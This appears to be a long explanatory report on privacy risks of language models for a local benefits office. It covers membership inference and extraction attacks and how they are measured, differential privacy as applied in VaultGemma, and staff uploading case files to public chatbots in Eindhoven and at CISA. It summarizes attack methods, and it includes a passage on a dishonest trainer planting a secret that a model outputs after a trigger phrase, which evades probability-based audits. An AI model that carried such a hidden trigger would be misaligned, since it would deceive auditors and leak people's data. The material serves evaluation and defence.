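Suppose the average error on the school report is 2.9 for models that trained on it and 3.0 for models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's error is 2.85, that error is about 2.7 times as likely if the report was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who began with even odds would now be 73% sure that the model trained on the report.

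The attack is expensive because the attacker must train all the reference models, ideally with the same design as the target model and on similar data. Few real attackers could do this, so the attack is a good measure of the worst case.

### Results by model size

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) were the first to run this attack on language models at a realistic scale, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with GPT-2's design on web text, using pools of up to 100 million examples, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. Each attack used 128 reference models because doubling the number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

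In the main comparison, each model went through its training data once. Larger models got proportionally more data, at 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
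| 1 billion | 0.553 |

The attack beats guessing at every size but never reaches 0.7, and its score does not rise or fall steadily with size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results at all sizes. They suggest that the swings may come from small differences between training runs or from their rule for choosing the amount of data, but they did not establish the cause.

The pattern was much clearer when Hayes and colleagues trained every size of model on the same 8.3 million examples, with larger models consistently easier to attack. A town's archive also has a fixed size, so this result is probably the better guide to what would happen if the town picked a bigger model for its drafting tool. However, they trained their models from scratch, and the town would be fine-tuning.

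### Repeated data, and why extraction is a different risk

The attack worked better on models that had gone through their training data more than once. Its AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model that made one pass over the full training set. A second model of the same design made two passes over half of the data, which kept the total amount of training the same. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. Against a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often takes many passes, as at the hospital in Munich, so fine-tuned models are closer to the upper end of this range than the single-pass models in the table.

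But at the lowest false-positive rates, where an attacker makes only very confident guesses, the attack did slightly worse after two passes than after one.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how exposed a record was to this attack and how easy it was to extract. They took the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, and 713 of them were in it. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

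An agency that tests only for extraction could therefore approve a model that does not reproduce any of the letters it was trained on but still reveals whose they were.

The conference version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, adds that many individual decisions are no more reliable than a coin flip. Chance differences in training, such as the order of the data, can lead the attack to flag a record as training data for one model but not for another.

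### Classifiers that never query the model

This attack's AUC was below 0.7, while several earlier papers reported about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less compute. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that such figures are unreliable. Researchers without access to the training data had assembled test sets afterwards, often using old text as members and text from after the training cutoff as non-members. The two groups then differ in ways unrelated to the model.

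Das and colleagues built "blind" classifiers that read only the text, without querying a model. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members of the training data and pages about events after 2022 as non-members. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the members. A rule that looked for the latest date in the text identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

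Blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight test sets examined. For one set of scientific articles, the classifier labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false positives, while the best attack had found 5.9% at a 1% false-positive rate. Even articles from consecutive months differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template.

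This affects the matched comparison a town might run on its own model. Letters written after training are convenient controls, but if the office has since moved or renamed a benefit, the new letters will be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization. Holding back randomly chosen letters before training is safer. The town can then check that a word-count classifier can't tell them from the letters used in training.

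### What still works on clean data

Two benchmarks from 2026 apply this check, with different results. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Pythia models, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the models during training. It takes a copy from late in the first pass through the data and treats text used before that point as members and text used after it as non-members. Four kinds of blind classifier did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Six published attacks scored AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none significantly better than guessing. The benchmark left out attacks that need many reference models because they would have taken too much computing power.

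In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary, and where possible by date and quality, and discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A blind classifier, which sees only the text and not the model, averaged 0.50 on these matched sets, no better than chance. The best attacks averaged 0.68, so they do detect some real signal of membership. One of them compares the model's error with how well a compression program shrinks the text, a measure Carlini and colleagues had already used in the GPT-2 search.

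The attacks' success varied widely with the kind of text. The better attacks averaged 0.86 on three sets of purpose-built maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. On academic papers they scored 0.50. The subject doesn't explain the difference, because they scored only 0.61 on maths discussions from a web forum. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because the most duplicated web text was harder to detect than maths problems that occurred once or twice.

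The two benchmarks give fairly similar results on ordinary pretraining text, on which even the best attack in OLMo-Detect averaged 0.61. It would be hard to prove from a chatbot's behaviour that one web page was in its training data. Nobody seems to have tested a collection of official letters in this way. Letters written to a template may be more like the maths problems than like web pages, which would make them easier to detect.

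Detecting a whole collection is easier than detecting one record, because weak signals add up. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work that pools the scores of many texts to test whether a model trained on a dataset. A person or family with many records, such as forty letters in the archive, is also easier to detect than one with a single record. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021), attacks worked better when they averaged over all of a patient's records than when they used one at a time.

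### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually combines a small dataset with several passes, and both seem to help the attacker. Gomez (2026) worked out in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* that, for models that match images with captions, the gap between members and non-members is at most proportional to the number of passes divided by the number of training examples. Ten passes over 10,000 letters give a ratio of one in a thousand, while one pass over ten billion web pages gives one in ten billion. In Gomez's experiments, one attack's AUC fell from 94% to 51% as the training set grew. The formula may not carry over to language models, but its direction is consistent with Hayes and colleagues' results on repeated data.

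Removing identifying details from training data doesn't prevent such attacks. *De-identification is not enough* reports an attack that reached an AUC of 0.79 against a model trained on 8,066 de-identified clinical notes to assign diagnosis codes. Cutting the notes from 4,000 to 1,500 tokens lowered the AUC to 0.76 but made the model worse at assigning codes.

Another proposal is to train a "student" model on other text to imitate a model trained on private records, then share only the student. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, an attack scored 0.71 on a deliberately overfitted model and 0.55 on its student. But the student had failed to learn the task and gave nearly the same answer to everything, so its lower score is weak evidence that imitation protects patients.

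Savine's results on drug side effects are in a similar range. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports a substantially stronger attack on fine-tuned models that requires full access to the parameters. The attack nudges the model towards getting a record wrong and measures how much the model's internal state changes. But the non-members were either facts from after the model's training cutoff or questions with a false answer swapped in. A blind classifier might separate many of those from the members, so the reported advantage needs a cleaner test.

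### One member in a thousand

When members are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the earlier example of a town with 100,000 families. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is in the training data, and someone with records on 100,000 people uses an attack with a true-positive rate of 5%.

| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 0.5% |
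| 0.01% | 5 of 100 | 10 of 99,900 | 33% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the list of people the attack flags is nearly useless. At 0.01%, a third of the people on the list were in the training data, although the attack finds no more of them than it does at 1%.

A short formula covers both cases:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 5 in the first row and by 500 in the second. An estranged relative who thinks there is a 50% chance that the department has a file would be 83% sure after a flag in the first case and 99.8% sure in the second. If the attack doesn't flag the report, the relative learns almost nothing, because the attack misses 95% of members.

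*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* recommends that researchers report the share of flags that are correct at several ratios of members to non-members, such as 1 to 10 and 1 to 50. An agency should ask for these figures and for the number of controls behind the false-positive rate. By the counting rule for matched comparisons, a tester needs at least 9,999 controls to state a rate of 0.01%.

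### Who the average leaves out

Most people may be safe from an attack that identifies a few almost every time. If 9,900 of 10,000 patients have an individual AUC of 0.5 and the other 100 have an AUC of 1.0, the average is 0.505, which most reports would describe as no better than guessing.

Knolle and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in medical classifiers, which predict a diagnosis or another outcome rather than generate text. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each one they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then calculated a separate AUC for every record:

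record AUC = Φ((mean with − mean without) / √(variance with + variance without))

The means and variances describe the models' confidence in the correct answer, with and without the record in training, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The school report works as an example if we use error instead of confidence and reverse the sign. Its gap of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.1 give an AUC of 0.76, and a standard deviation of 0.04 would raise the AUC to 0.96. Each patient's score was the highest among their records, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

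In every dataset, the attack had near-perfect scores on a small group of patients, though its overall result was close to guessing. These scores measure the attack's success across many training runs, so they don't come from a single model on which it happened to do well.

Bigger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model and for one in ten with the largest. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the team counted each photograph as one person. Exposure also rose with model size on a much larger set of chest X-rays, though the attack was less successful there overall.

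The exposed patients often belonged to small groups. Patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1% of emergency records more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings that suggested cancer were overrepresented almost 13-fold, even though the model's only task was to estimate breast density. In a benefits office, a similarly exposed family might be one whose circumstances appear in no other letter.

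For some emergency patients, an attacker needed only age, sex, main complaint and vital signs to tell whether their records were in the training data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records also shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later ones, including some from after the patient's health had changed. If the same is true of letters, a relative might be able to test whether a family was in the training data using a document the department has never seen.

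Knolle and colleagues did not test models that generate text, and call this an open direction for research. Maricato's method did not beat a blind classifier on average, but it recovered email addresses from Pythia, which suggests a similar imbalance in language models.

If a supplier reports an AUC of 0.52, one attack did badly on an average record, but it might still succeed on some families, and a stronger attack might do better. Measuring each family's risk separately would mean training a couple of hundred versions of the model. Knolle and colleagues could do this because most of their models had only about 1.5 million parameters, but few agencies could afford it for a language model. Differential privacy avoids the need for these measurements because it limits how well any attack can do against every record it covers, including the most unusual ones.

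## VaultGemma: a model trained with a mathematical privacy guarantee

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. According to Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, it was the largest open model of its kind at the time. It was trained on the same mixture of text as Google's Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, so a crawled copy of the caseworker's letter could have been included. With the models discussed so far, the town could only test whether the letter was exposed by trying to extract it. VaultGemma comes with a proven limit on what any such attempt can achieve, although the guarantee covers less than the word "private" suggests.

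### What differential privacy promises

Imagine two training runs, one on a collection that includes the letter and one on the same collection without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could end in many different models. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be almost as likely with the letter as without it. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one privacy unit, and for any set S of possible models:

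Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any set of models, such as all those that write the family's address when given the opening of the letter. If training without the letter would produce a model in S with probability p, training with the letter would produce one with probability at most e^ε × p + δ.

An epsilon of 0 would mean that the letter made no difference. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2.0 allows a factor of about 7.4, while an epsilon of 8 allows almost 3,000. Ponomareva and colleagues consider values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. Delta is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break the limit. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of privacy units. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make roughly 12.7 billion units of 1,024 tokens. Its delta is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion, which is close to that threshold but slightly above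 it.

The definition doesn't depend on any particular attack, so the limit also holds against methods that nobody has invented yet. It also holds whatever people do with the finished model, as long as they don't use the training data again. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a writing task made it reproduce long passages of novels, but fine-tuning could not recover a letter that had barely influenced VaultGemma during training.

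### How the training works

Google used the standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which changes the ordinary training loop as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of sequences, giving each one the same small chance of selection.
2. For each sequence separately, calculate the change to the parameters that would make its tokens more likely. This is the sequence's gradient.
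3. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no sequence can pull harder than the limit allows.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Divide the result by the batch size and adjust the parameters.
6. Repeat, while software called a privacy accountant tracks how much each round could reveal and converts the total into epsilon and delta.

Step 3 matters most for unusual texts. A letter about circumstances that appear nowhere else in the training data would normally change the parameters a lot, but clipping applies the same limit to its effect as to that of a standard appeal notice. The noise then makes it difficult to tell whether the letter had any effect.

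*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that training ran for 100,000 rounds with about 518,000 sequences in each. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, too little to hide a sequence well if that sequence were in every round. Much of the protection comes from the random selection, because a given sequence has about a 1-in-25,000 chance of being in any one round.

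### What an epsilon of 2 permits

Under the definition, a membership test's true-positive rate can be at most about 7.4 times its false-positive rate. A positive result can therefore multiply the odds that a document was in the training data by at most about 7.4. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the document was in the data or not could be at most 88% sure after a positive result. If someone tested a whole population in which one person in 1,000 had data in the training set, at most 0.7% of the positive results would be correct.

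Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, express the limit as an advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The maximum advantage is tanh(ε/2), which is 0.76 for an epsilon of 2. A tester would reach it by flagging 88% of members and 12% of non-members, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.88.

That ceiling seems weak, because the likelihood-ratio attack with 4,000 reference models never reached an AUC of 0.7 in its main comparison, even against models with no privacy protection. The guarantee is more useful for limiting a tester's most confident guesses. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a tester can identify at most 0.074% of VaultGemma's training sequences, and this limit applies to every individual sequence.

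The protection against extraction depends on how easily an attacker could guess the secret without the model. Che and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of success is at most the chance of guessing it unaided, multiplied by the same factor. If that chance is one in a million, VaultGemma can raise it to at most about 7 in a million. For a house number on a street with 50 houses, a guess is already right 2% of the time, and the limit is 15%.

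We can also use the rule to calculate how hard a secret must be to guess. At an epsilon of 2, a secret needs at least 739 equally likely values to keep a single guess below a 1% chance of success, or about 74,000 if the attacker can submit 100 guesses. A random seven-digit telephone number easily meets both thresholds, but the name of a child's school in a small town meets neither. Anything the attacker already knows leaves fewer likely values, so the relative who knows half of the letter has an advantage here too.

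### When the secret appears more than once

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. If the same secret appears in several sequences, the simplest calculation multiplies epsilon by the number of sequences, so the factor by which the secret is allowed to change the probability of an output grows exponentially with that number.

| Sequences that contain the secret | Allowed factor | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million guess |
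|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 162,755 | 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | no limit |

At seven sequences the simple formula gives a probability above 100%, so it sets no limit. Che and colleagues use a tighter group formula for duplicated text. Combined with their extraction limit, it gives a ceiling of about 89%, which is still almost no protection.

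Google gave higher-quality sources more weight in the training mixture, so the letter could be duplicated there even if nobody had repeated it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that the mixture could contain a single document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee treats those copies as separate units. A long report is also split into several sequences, each of which may name the family. Short documents share a sequence, so one unit can cover several letters.

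Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model in a post also titled *VaultGemma*, write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. Developers want this behaviour for facts such as the capital of France, but the guarantee makes no distinction between those facts and a family's address that appears on forty web pages.

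These ceilings describe the worst case, and the actual risk is probably much lower. Google ran the standard 50-token prefix test on about a million training passages and also counted copies with up to 10% of the text changed. It detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The proof already made this result very likely for passages that occurred once, so the test is more informative about repeated text, where the proof guarantees little. But a random sample can easily miss the rare passage that occurs dozens of times, and the test is weak evidence about short secrets such as telephone numbers.

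### What the privacy costs

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-C (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
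| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on all six tests. It beats GPT-2 on some of them and trails it on the others. On the harder science questions, which mostly offer four choices, it does little better than guessing. Google says private training now gives results comparable to those of ordinary training from about five years earlier. That may be slightly generous, since GPT-2 was more than six years old when VaultGemma came out.

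The largest loss is on TriviaQA, which makes sense because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents, and the training is designed to ignore information that rare.

More computing power can recover part of the loss. The noise in each round doesn't depend on how many sequences are in the batch, so a larger batch drowns it out. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the trade-off by training language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with 18 different amounts of noise. They then calculated the best use of a fixed budget:

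- The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model. With 10²² arithmetic operations, they put it at about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion.
- Ordinary training needs about 20 tokens per parameter. Private training with an epsilon between 1 and 10 typically needs between 1,000 and 100,000.
- Past a certain point, extra computing hardly helps unless the developer also adds data or accepts a larger epsilon.

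VaultGemma fits this pattern. Its training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, over 100,000 rounds on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. The training data also had to be very large. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally at an epsilon of about 10 could require data from a billion people. With the same number of operations, ordinary training could produce a model of roughly 20 billion parameters.

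Nobody seems to have released a larger model trained privately from scratch since then. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the evidence that differential privacy works at production scale. A town could not train such a model itself, so its choice is between VaultGemma and a more capable model without the guarantee.

VaultGemma is also awkward to use for office work. Google released only the pretrained version, which continues text but was not trained to follow instructions. Its input is limited to 1,024 tokens, so a two-page letter with a few lines of instructions might not fit.

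### More invented facts

A weaker model may know less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models fill the gaps in their knowledge with false statements, which is worse than leaving them empty.

Researchers gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model then split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the real one. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On AI products, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, even though OpenAI trained it before those articles existed. VaultGemma's training data very likely included the articles, but this gave it no measurable advantage over GPT-2 on those topics.

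The effect also appeared when the team fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI that were newer than its pretraining data. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. GPT-J scored 32.9% without fine-tuning on the new articles, so private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8 produced no measurable gain in its knowledge of AI.

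Automated fact-checkers make mistakes, so five graduate students also judged the claims from 30 articles. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The sample is small, but the private model also scored lower on the automated checks.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the problem partly to noise, which spreads the model's probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A drafting tool with this weakness might put the wrong deadline in a letter about an appeal.

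The team also tested repeated information by inventing facts about fictional places and training a small GPT-2 model for 15 passes over text that contained each fact up to 60 times. Without the privacy guarantee, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 13 or lower, it learned none of them, even after 900 repetitions. So a secret can be repeated far more often than the proof covers without the model learning it. The experiment was small, though, and VaultGemma does know some trivia, so it must learn facts that are repeated often enough. No published test shows how many repetitions it would take to learn a telephone number.

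### Private fine-tuning on the town's letters

DP-SGD also works for fine-tuning. A town could use it to fine-tune a strong ordinary model on its letters, which would limit what the model learns from them and cost far less than private pretraining. Fine-tuning VaultGemma without DP-SGD would leave the letters unprotected, though the web pages it was pretrained on would still be protected.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how much private fine-tuning helps against a strong membership attack. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in four ways on several datasets. Two, English chat summaries and German Wikipedia, were unlike Pythia's pretraining data. The others, including books, code and Enron emails, came from the same collection as that data.

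| Epsilon | Average AUC, unfamiliar data | Average AUC, familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Private training greatly reduced leakage. At an epsilon of 8, data that resembled the pretraining collection leaked somewhat more than other data, whether or not the model had already seen those exact texts. This might apply to an office whose letters reuse wording from its public website. Leakage also depended on the training method. On data unlike the pretraining collection, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for training every parameter.

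The bottom row looks wrong, however. An epsilon of 0.1 caps the AUC at about 0.525 for any protected record, so averages of 0.61 and 0.64 can't come from what the private model memorized if the training was correct. The attack's reference model may explain them. The team trained it on a different portion of the same data, and if that portion contained the records used as non-members, the attack may have picked up what the reference model had learned. A fault in the private training is another possible explanation, and a more worrying one. A simpler attack that used the original Pythia for comparison scored 0.51 at this setting, in line with the cap. I would be cautious about using the 0.61 and 0.64 to argue that differential privacy fails in practice.

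 The firmer finding is the drop from nearly perfect detection to about 0.75 at an epsilon of 8.

### Choosing what counts as one unit

The most serious objection to VaultGemma's guarantee is that it covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, while people care about protecting themselves and their families. Forty letters about one family would fill at least forty sequences or parts of sequences, and the table of repeated secrets stops at seven.

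Google responds that web text has no reliable owner. Sinha and McKenna call the sequence a natural unit to protect in such mixed data, but agree that protecting all of a user's data together would be better wherever data clearly map to users. Ponomareva and colleagues go further and advise developers to protect whole users or larger units whenever they can. They add that truly protecting each person is almost never possible, since people share accounts, hold several, or appear in what others write.

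A family-services archive is easier to divide than the web because every letter has a case number. The town could make the whole case file the privacy unit, so that epsilon applied to all forty letters together. Some information would still appear in more than one file, such as details about a grandmother involved in two cases, but only a few files would share it.

Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that good private fine-tuning needs at least tens of thousands of units. An archive with 10,000 letters from 500 families has 500 units if the family is the unit, which is far too few. A national benefits agency with millions of claimants could meet that minimum. For the town, a model trained under the stronger guarantee would probably learn almost nothing from the letters.

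### Public text underneath a private model

Most private fine-tuning starts from an ordinary pretrained model because the results are much better. On a standard image recognition test, a model trained privately from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. A model that had first been trained without privacy on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini cite these figures in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), but object to calling the result private. People put information online for one purpose, or others post it without asking them, and the pretrained model may have memorized it. If a "privacy-preserving" model revealed a woman's address, she would learn that her data was not in the set the developer chose to protect. Tramèr and his colleagues fear that such cases would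 damage trust in other uses of differential privacy, such as census statistics.

They also doubt that the high scores would carry over to sensitive work. Every category in one popular "private" image test also appears in the public data used for pretraining, so the model has little left to learn in the private step. Child-protection letters are much rarer on the web than the kinds of pictures in that test, so public pretraining would probably help less with them.

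VaultGemma addresses the complaint about pretraining. If the town fine-tuned it privately, both stages would have a guarantee, but the base model is weak. Developers could also pretrain on curated text or text whose authors had consented, though Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether that would work as well. A town that privately fine-tuned an ordinary model could truthfully say that the guarantee covers its letters but not the people in the pretraining data.

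### Audits that miss a secret

Differential privacy depends on correct software. Google first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches and later switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise. Outsiders can't see such choices in the finished model, so they might want to check the privacy claim with an audit.

Many audits measure the probability a model assigns to a given text. Che and colleagues show that this method can flag a text that nobody can extract, because the model holds a measurable trace of it. The method can also miss a secret that the model outputs word for word after a trigger phrase, because the model assigns the secret itself an ordinary probability. On billion-parameter models, the researchers recovered a planted secret with a single prompt after the usual audits had found nothing.

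The second failure requires a dishonest or compromised party that controls the training run. Someone who can only add documents to another developer's training data can't cause it, and the effect disappears if the model also trains on the secret text in the normal way. An honest supplier is therefore unlikely to cause it by accident, but a town that sends its archive to an unknown fine-tuning service should take the possibility more seriously.

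The same trigger would not defeat a real differential privacy guarantee, because the definition covers every prompt. But an audit can't confirm that the guarantee is real, and a clean result from a probability-based audit shows little. One successful extraction of a planted random string, however, is strong evidence that something went wrong.

Buyers therefore need to examine the claim as well as the model. The US guidance, NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. A town should ask for epsilon, delta, the privacy unit and the maximum number of units that one family's data can fill. It should also ask which stages of training the guarantee covers and which training runs it compares. VaultGemma's guarantee compares training on a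 sequence with training on a blank in its place. Other developers compare training on a sequence with training on a different one, which Ponomareva and colleagues regard as about twice as strong a promise at the same epsilon.

### Prompts, logs and looked-up documents

The guarantee covers what the finished model reveals about its training data, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that it does not cover who sees the data during training or use. The developer still holds every training document in readable form. They also worry that the strongest models are too large for people's own devices, so users send private text to a cloud provider. VaultGemma is small enough to run on the town's own computers, which avoids that transfer.

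Protecting prompts is a separate problem from protecting training data. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 publicly available tools that promise to protect what people type into chatbots. Close to half run the model locally, and the rest remove sensitive words or use protected hardware. None uses differential privacy, although researchers have proposed many ways to apply it to prompts.

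VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover a letter that the caseworker pastes into the model, a letter that an assistant built on it retrieves from the town's files, or the logs of a company that hosts the model.

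## Staff pasting files into public chatbots: Eindhoven and the US cybersecurity agency

A public chatbot is a consumer AI service that people use without a contract between its provider and their employer. If the caseworker pastes the family's letter into one, the provider gets a copy that isn't covered by any agreement with the town, and the town may never find out. In 2025, staff did this with youth-care records in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, contracting papers at the US cybersecurity agency, and flood victims' details in Australia.

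### Youth-care records in Eindhoven

In autumn 2025 Eindhoven, a city in the south of the Netherlands, analysed what its employees had sent to public AI websites from 23 September to 23 October. Lintermans's *Privacy and LLMs* relays the city's announcement that employees had uploaded many files with personal data about residents and colleagues. The total was reportedly 2,368 files, or nearly 80 a day. In a letter to the council, the city mentioned CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, the law that makes Dutch municipalities responsible for youth care. Most of the files came from social services, so the caseworker's letter would have been typical.

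The city reported the breach to the Dutch Data Protection Authority on 23 October. It blocked ChatGPT and similar sites, told staff to use only Microsoft's Copilot inside the city's secured environment, tightened its monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files.

Eindhoven's request that OpenAI delete the files was sensible, but it can't achieve much. It covers only the copies that OpenAI stores, and nobody can delete one family's details from a model already trained on them. Files that staff sent to other providers would need separate requests. Eindhoven also had no contract that would let it check whether the files had been deleted.

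The city could not work out how much its staff had uploaded before 23 September, so it did not inform the affected people personally. A mother with a youth-care file in Eindhoven therefore cannot find out whether a caseworker uploaded it. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by that date, so the 30 days cover a small part of the period in which staff could have used it. Multiplying 80 files a day by three years would not give a meaningful total, because nobody knows how quickly staff began uploading files.

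Eindhoven already had a poor record on privacy. According to Cursor's *Municipality of Eindhoven is not adequately protecting residents’ privacy*, the regulator warned the city in 2022, found its improvement plan inadequate and announced plans to supervise it more closely. One complaint was that Eindhoven reported data breaches late. This time the city filed its report on the last day of the period it had examined, so it may now be reporting breaches sooner.

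### An exception for the acting director

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which prohibited most employees from using ChatGPT. Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director from May 2025, had an exception.

In January 2026 Politico reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* reports that the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". According to four officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, automated security alerts notified DHS of the uploads but did not prevent them, and the department began a review of whether federal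 information had been exposed.

CISA did not dispute that its acting director had used the tool. Its spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, said that he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited", according to Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*. McCarthy did not specify the controls in the remarks that Hansen quotes. She also said that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, while Politico's sources described alerts as late as the first week of August. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats her statement as disproving the sources' dates. Each account rests only on one side's statements, and a dated list of the alerts would settle the dispute.

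Permission to use a chatbot is also different from permission to put marked documents into it. In a letter of 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked what the exception was meant to cover, what guidance came with it, and what Gottumukkala did (Grassley, 2026). He also requested a copy of every uploaded document and the unredacted review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. CISA had until 19 February to answer the eight questions. Neither an answer nor the review seems to be public, so outsiders still don't know what the documents contained.

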